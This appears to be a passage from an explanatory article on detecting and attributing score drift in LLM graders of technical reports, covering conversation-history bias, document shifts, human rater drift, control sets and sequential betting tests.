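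It is less certain that separate grading is more accurate. Separate grading placed 42% of the low-graded reports in the bottom fifth, against 33% and 25% with history, but those percentages suggest a group of about 12 reports, so the differences amount to one or two reports. The study also covered only one course and tested the effect of history on only one model. Both models in the study date from 2025 and are well behind the best of 2026. The study doesn't give the average score in each condition, so it's unclear whether history made Grok harsher or more lenient.

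*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured which way earlier answers push later ones, using yes-or-no questions simpler than grading, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Twelve models answered the questions either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. On average, the history moved the models' answers about five percentage points towards the more common earlier answer. The effect was about twice as large on questions where the model had been unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so starting a new conversation after every ten reports would not help much.

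Putting many documents into one request causes a similar problem. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), small open models judged short student answers and social-media comments in random groups of 25. Regrouping them changed 11–22% of the decisions, while overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. Both the neighbouring texts and the verdicts the model had already written affected its decisions. A majority vote over nine orderings of each group left more than half of the changes. Grading one report per request avoids both problems.

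### A new kind of document

An unchanged grader can also lose agreement with experts because the documents have changed. A prompt fitted to water-treatment reports may work badly on next year's footbridge reports. *PromptOps* calls this judge drift and studies it with online-shop chatbot conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. Each stream contained 500 conversation turns, and the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after turn 214.

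A program revised the grader's prompt at fixed points, using only the human scores seen so far. One method rewrote only the rubric. With it, GPT-5.4-nano's mean absolute error rose from 0.37 shortly before the change to 0.66 right after it, about 12% worse than with the original prompt. By the end of the stream, further revisions had lowered the error to 0.52, which was 25% better than with the original prompt but still above 0.37. The prompt had probably become too specialised to the earlier cases, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

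The timing of the revisions mattered because the schedule had none between turns 163 and 265. The researchers also tried revising whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, which lowered the error over the whole stream from the schedule's 0.53 to 0.47. A slower trigger, with a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, did slightly worse than the schedule, at 0.56. With a second method, which could revise the whole prompt, the error was 0.59 on the schedule, 0.54 with the slower trigger and 0.49 with the quicker one.

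The experiment assumed that a human score arrived immediately after every turn. An engineer who marks one design report in ten would need 200 reports to fill a window of 20 human scores. For annual projects, it makes more sense to have the engineer mark a small random sample of each new batch before releasing any LLM scores.

### Human graders over a marking period

Human graders' marks can drift within a single pile of reports. Researchers at the University of Michigan analysed more than 30 million grading records from Canvas, a system for managing courses. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* reports that assignments graded late got about 3 to 4 points less out of 100 than those graded early. Canvas sorts submissions by surname by default, and according to The Hechinger Report, students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points as a result.

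A drift of 3 to 4 points out of 100 is about 0.14 on a five-point scale. If the LLM grades every report in a fresh conversation, its signed error will appear to rise by that much from the first report to the last, although only the engineer has changed. Shuffling the reports before the engineer starts doesn't remove the drift, but it stops it from penalising the same teams every time.

Human graders can also drift in ways other than getting harsher. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters over five periods and found that their severity moved towards the group's average. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) also describes raters who use the ends of the scale more or less often over time, and raters who change with practice or fatigue. Under close supervision, the total effect can be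 small. Measurement Inc., a company that scores such tests, reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points.

Testing organisations check for rater drift by trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Raters rescore a set of responses that were first scored on an earlier occasion. The set may contain equal numbers of responses at each score or follow the original score distribution. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess warn that the usual statistics assume the wrong sampling model for such studies.

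A fixed reference can also remove drift that many people share. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), people compared answers from pairs of chatbots that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across 18 chatbots, and the rise was significant for 17 of them. Subtracting the trend seen in other unchanged pairs reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

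### Separating the causes with a control set

The same idea works for an LLM grader. A control set is a fixed set of human-marked documents that the grader rescores at intervals. Suppose the grader's average for new design reports is 3.5, up from 3.1 last year. Last year it gave a control set of 50 reports an average of 3.0, and it now gives the same reports 3.3. Those reports haven't changed, so:

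change due to the grader = 3.3 − 3.0 = 0.3

change due to the documents = (3.5 − 3.1) − 0.3 = 0.1

Both figures are uncertain. If the changes in the 50 control scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the part due to the grader is about 0.1 to 0.5. The part due to the documents could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the designer can't yet say that the teams wrote better reports.

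The calculation also assumes that the grader's scores rose equally for all reports. Suppose instead that the new version adds 0.6 to weak reports and nothing to the others. If half of the control set is weak, its average rises by 0.3. If only a fifth of the new reports are weak, the new version raises the batch's average by 0.12, and the other 0.28 of the increase comes from better work. The designer can measure the shift separately for weak, middling and strong control reports, then weight each result by that group's share of the new batch.

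The control set also needs fresh human marks periodically. Suppose the engineer originally gave these reports an average of 3.0 and now regrades them blind, mixed in with new ones. If the average is still 3.0, the human standard probably hasn't moved, and the grader has become 0.3 points too lenient. If the average has fallen to 2.7, the grader is 0.6 points above the engineer's current standard, and half of that gap comes from the engineer marking more strictly. If marks fell only for the reports without evidence about site conditions, the criteria have probably changed, and someone has to decide which version of the rubric applies before anyone corrects the grader.

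The engineer also has to mark a sample of each new batch, because rescoring the control set won't reveal errors on a new kind of document. The grader may score old water-treatment reports exactly as before and still misjudge reports on footbridges.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

A funder that receives proposals every day may want to check for drift after each one. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often produces many false alarms, because each test can cross the threshold by chance. In experiments in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a test repeated on a moving window of recent scores gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. *Who Drifted* replaces this test with a method that allows constant checking and also separates changes in the judge from changes in the system it scores. When the judge grades technical documents, the incoming documents take the place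 of that system.

1. **Set a baseline.** Before monitoring starts, the grader scores a human-marked control set. The average gap between its scores and the human marks is the baseline.
2. **Keep rescoring.** After every fifth new document, for example, the current grader rescores one control document chosen at random.
3. **Bet on a change.** For each criterion, the program places two imaginary bets, each with a stake of 1. One wins if the gap has risen since the baseline and the other wins if it has fallen.
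4. **Watch for an alarm.** If either stake grows past a set threshold, the program reports that the grader has changed.
5. **Watch the new documents.** Separate bets test whether scores for new documents have fallen. To save money, a cheap model scores every document and the main grader scores only a sample.
6. **Assign the cause.** If only the document alarm sounds, the cause is the documents. If the control alarm sounds first, or within a set waiting period after the document alarm, the cause is the grader.

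For the bet that the gap has risen, each rescored document changes the stake like this:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (gap − baseline))

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the program chooses using only earlier results. The method converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1, then converts the gap between the LLM's score and the human's so that 0.5 means they agree. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the engineer gave a report 3 out of 5 and the LLM now gives it 4, the converted gap is 0.625 and the stake becomes 1.125. If the LLM gives it 2 instead, the stake becomes 0.875.

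If the grader hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With five criteria and two bets on each, a threshold of 100 keeps the total risk of a false control alarm at or below 10%.

Li tested the method on chatbot replies and summaries. When a stricter prompt replaced the original one, scores for new items fell as if their quality had dropped. With 200 control items and a waiting period of 300 new items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in every run on summaries. The method was unreliable with a small control set. In a similar test with an artificial change in the judge's scores, it used 50 control items, rescored after every twentieth new item, and wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60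 runs.

If the grader and the documents change together, the method detects only the grader's change, so the designer has to correct the grader before drawing conclusions about the documents. The method is also slow. In the water-report example, with one criterion and a 10% limit on false alarms, detecting a rise of 0.3 would take around 50 rescorings, or 250 new reports. A course with 60 reports should instead rescore the whole control set before each batch and run a single test.

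### The size and lifespan of a control set

For that single test, the number of control reports depends on the smallest shift worth catching and on how much the changes vary between reports:

number of reports ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation of the changes / shift)²

With a standard deviation of 0.7, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 43 reports. A shift of 0.2 requires 96, and a shift of 0.1 requires 384. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100.

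A control set should also show whether the ranking has changed. Zhang and Yang use 48 proposals and about 200 requests, and put the minimum near 24 proposals. They check first whether more than half of the scores have the same value, and then whether the two model versions order the proposals less consistently than each version does when run twice. They treat the change as a shift in level only if neither is true. Their control sets gave inaccurate estimates of the size of some shifts. Going from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the control set but by 0.73 on a larger pool.

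The human marks in a control set become outdated when the experts' standard changes, and the documents become unrepresentative when the projects change. Like a held-out set, a control set also loses its value once a designer uses it to adjust the prompt or takes worked examples from it.

Another problem is that newer models may have memorised published documents. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers that had already been accepted or rejected from their titles alone, and it named the first author correctly in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Guo also found that Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance for all 11 decided papers it claimed to recognise, where about five would have been normal. Some of those papers had been rejected, so the apparent memorisation did not make the ratings more accurate. Unpublished reports are safer, as long as the provider doesn't train on them.

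Before replacing part of a control set, the designer should score the old and new documents with the same version of the grader. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether the next change in the average score comes from the grader or from the new documents.
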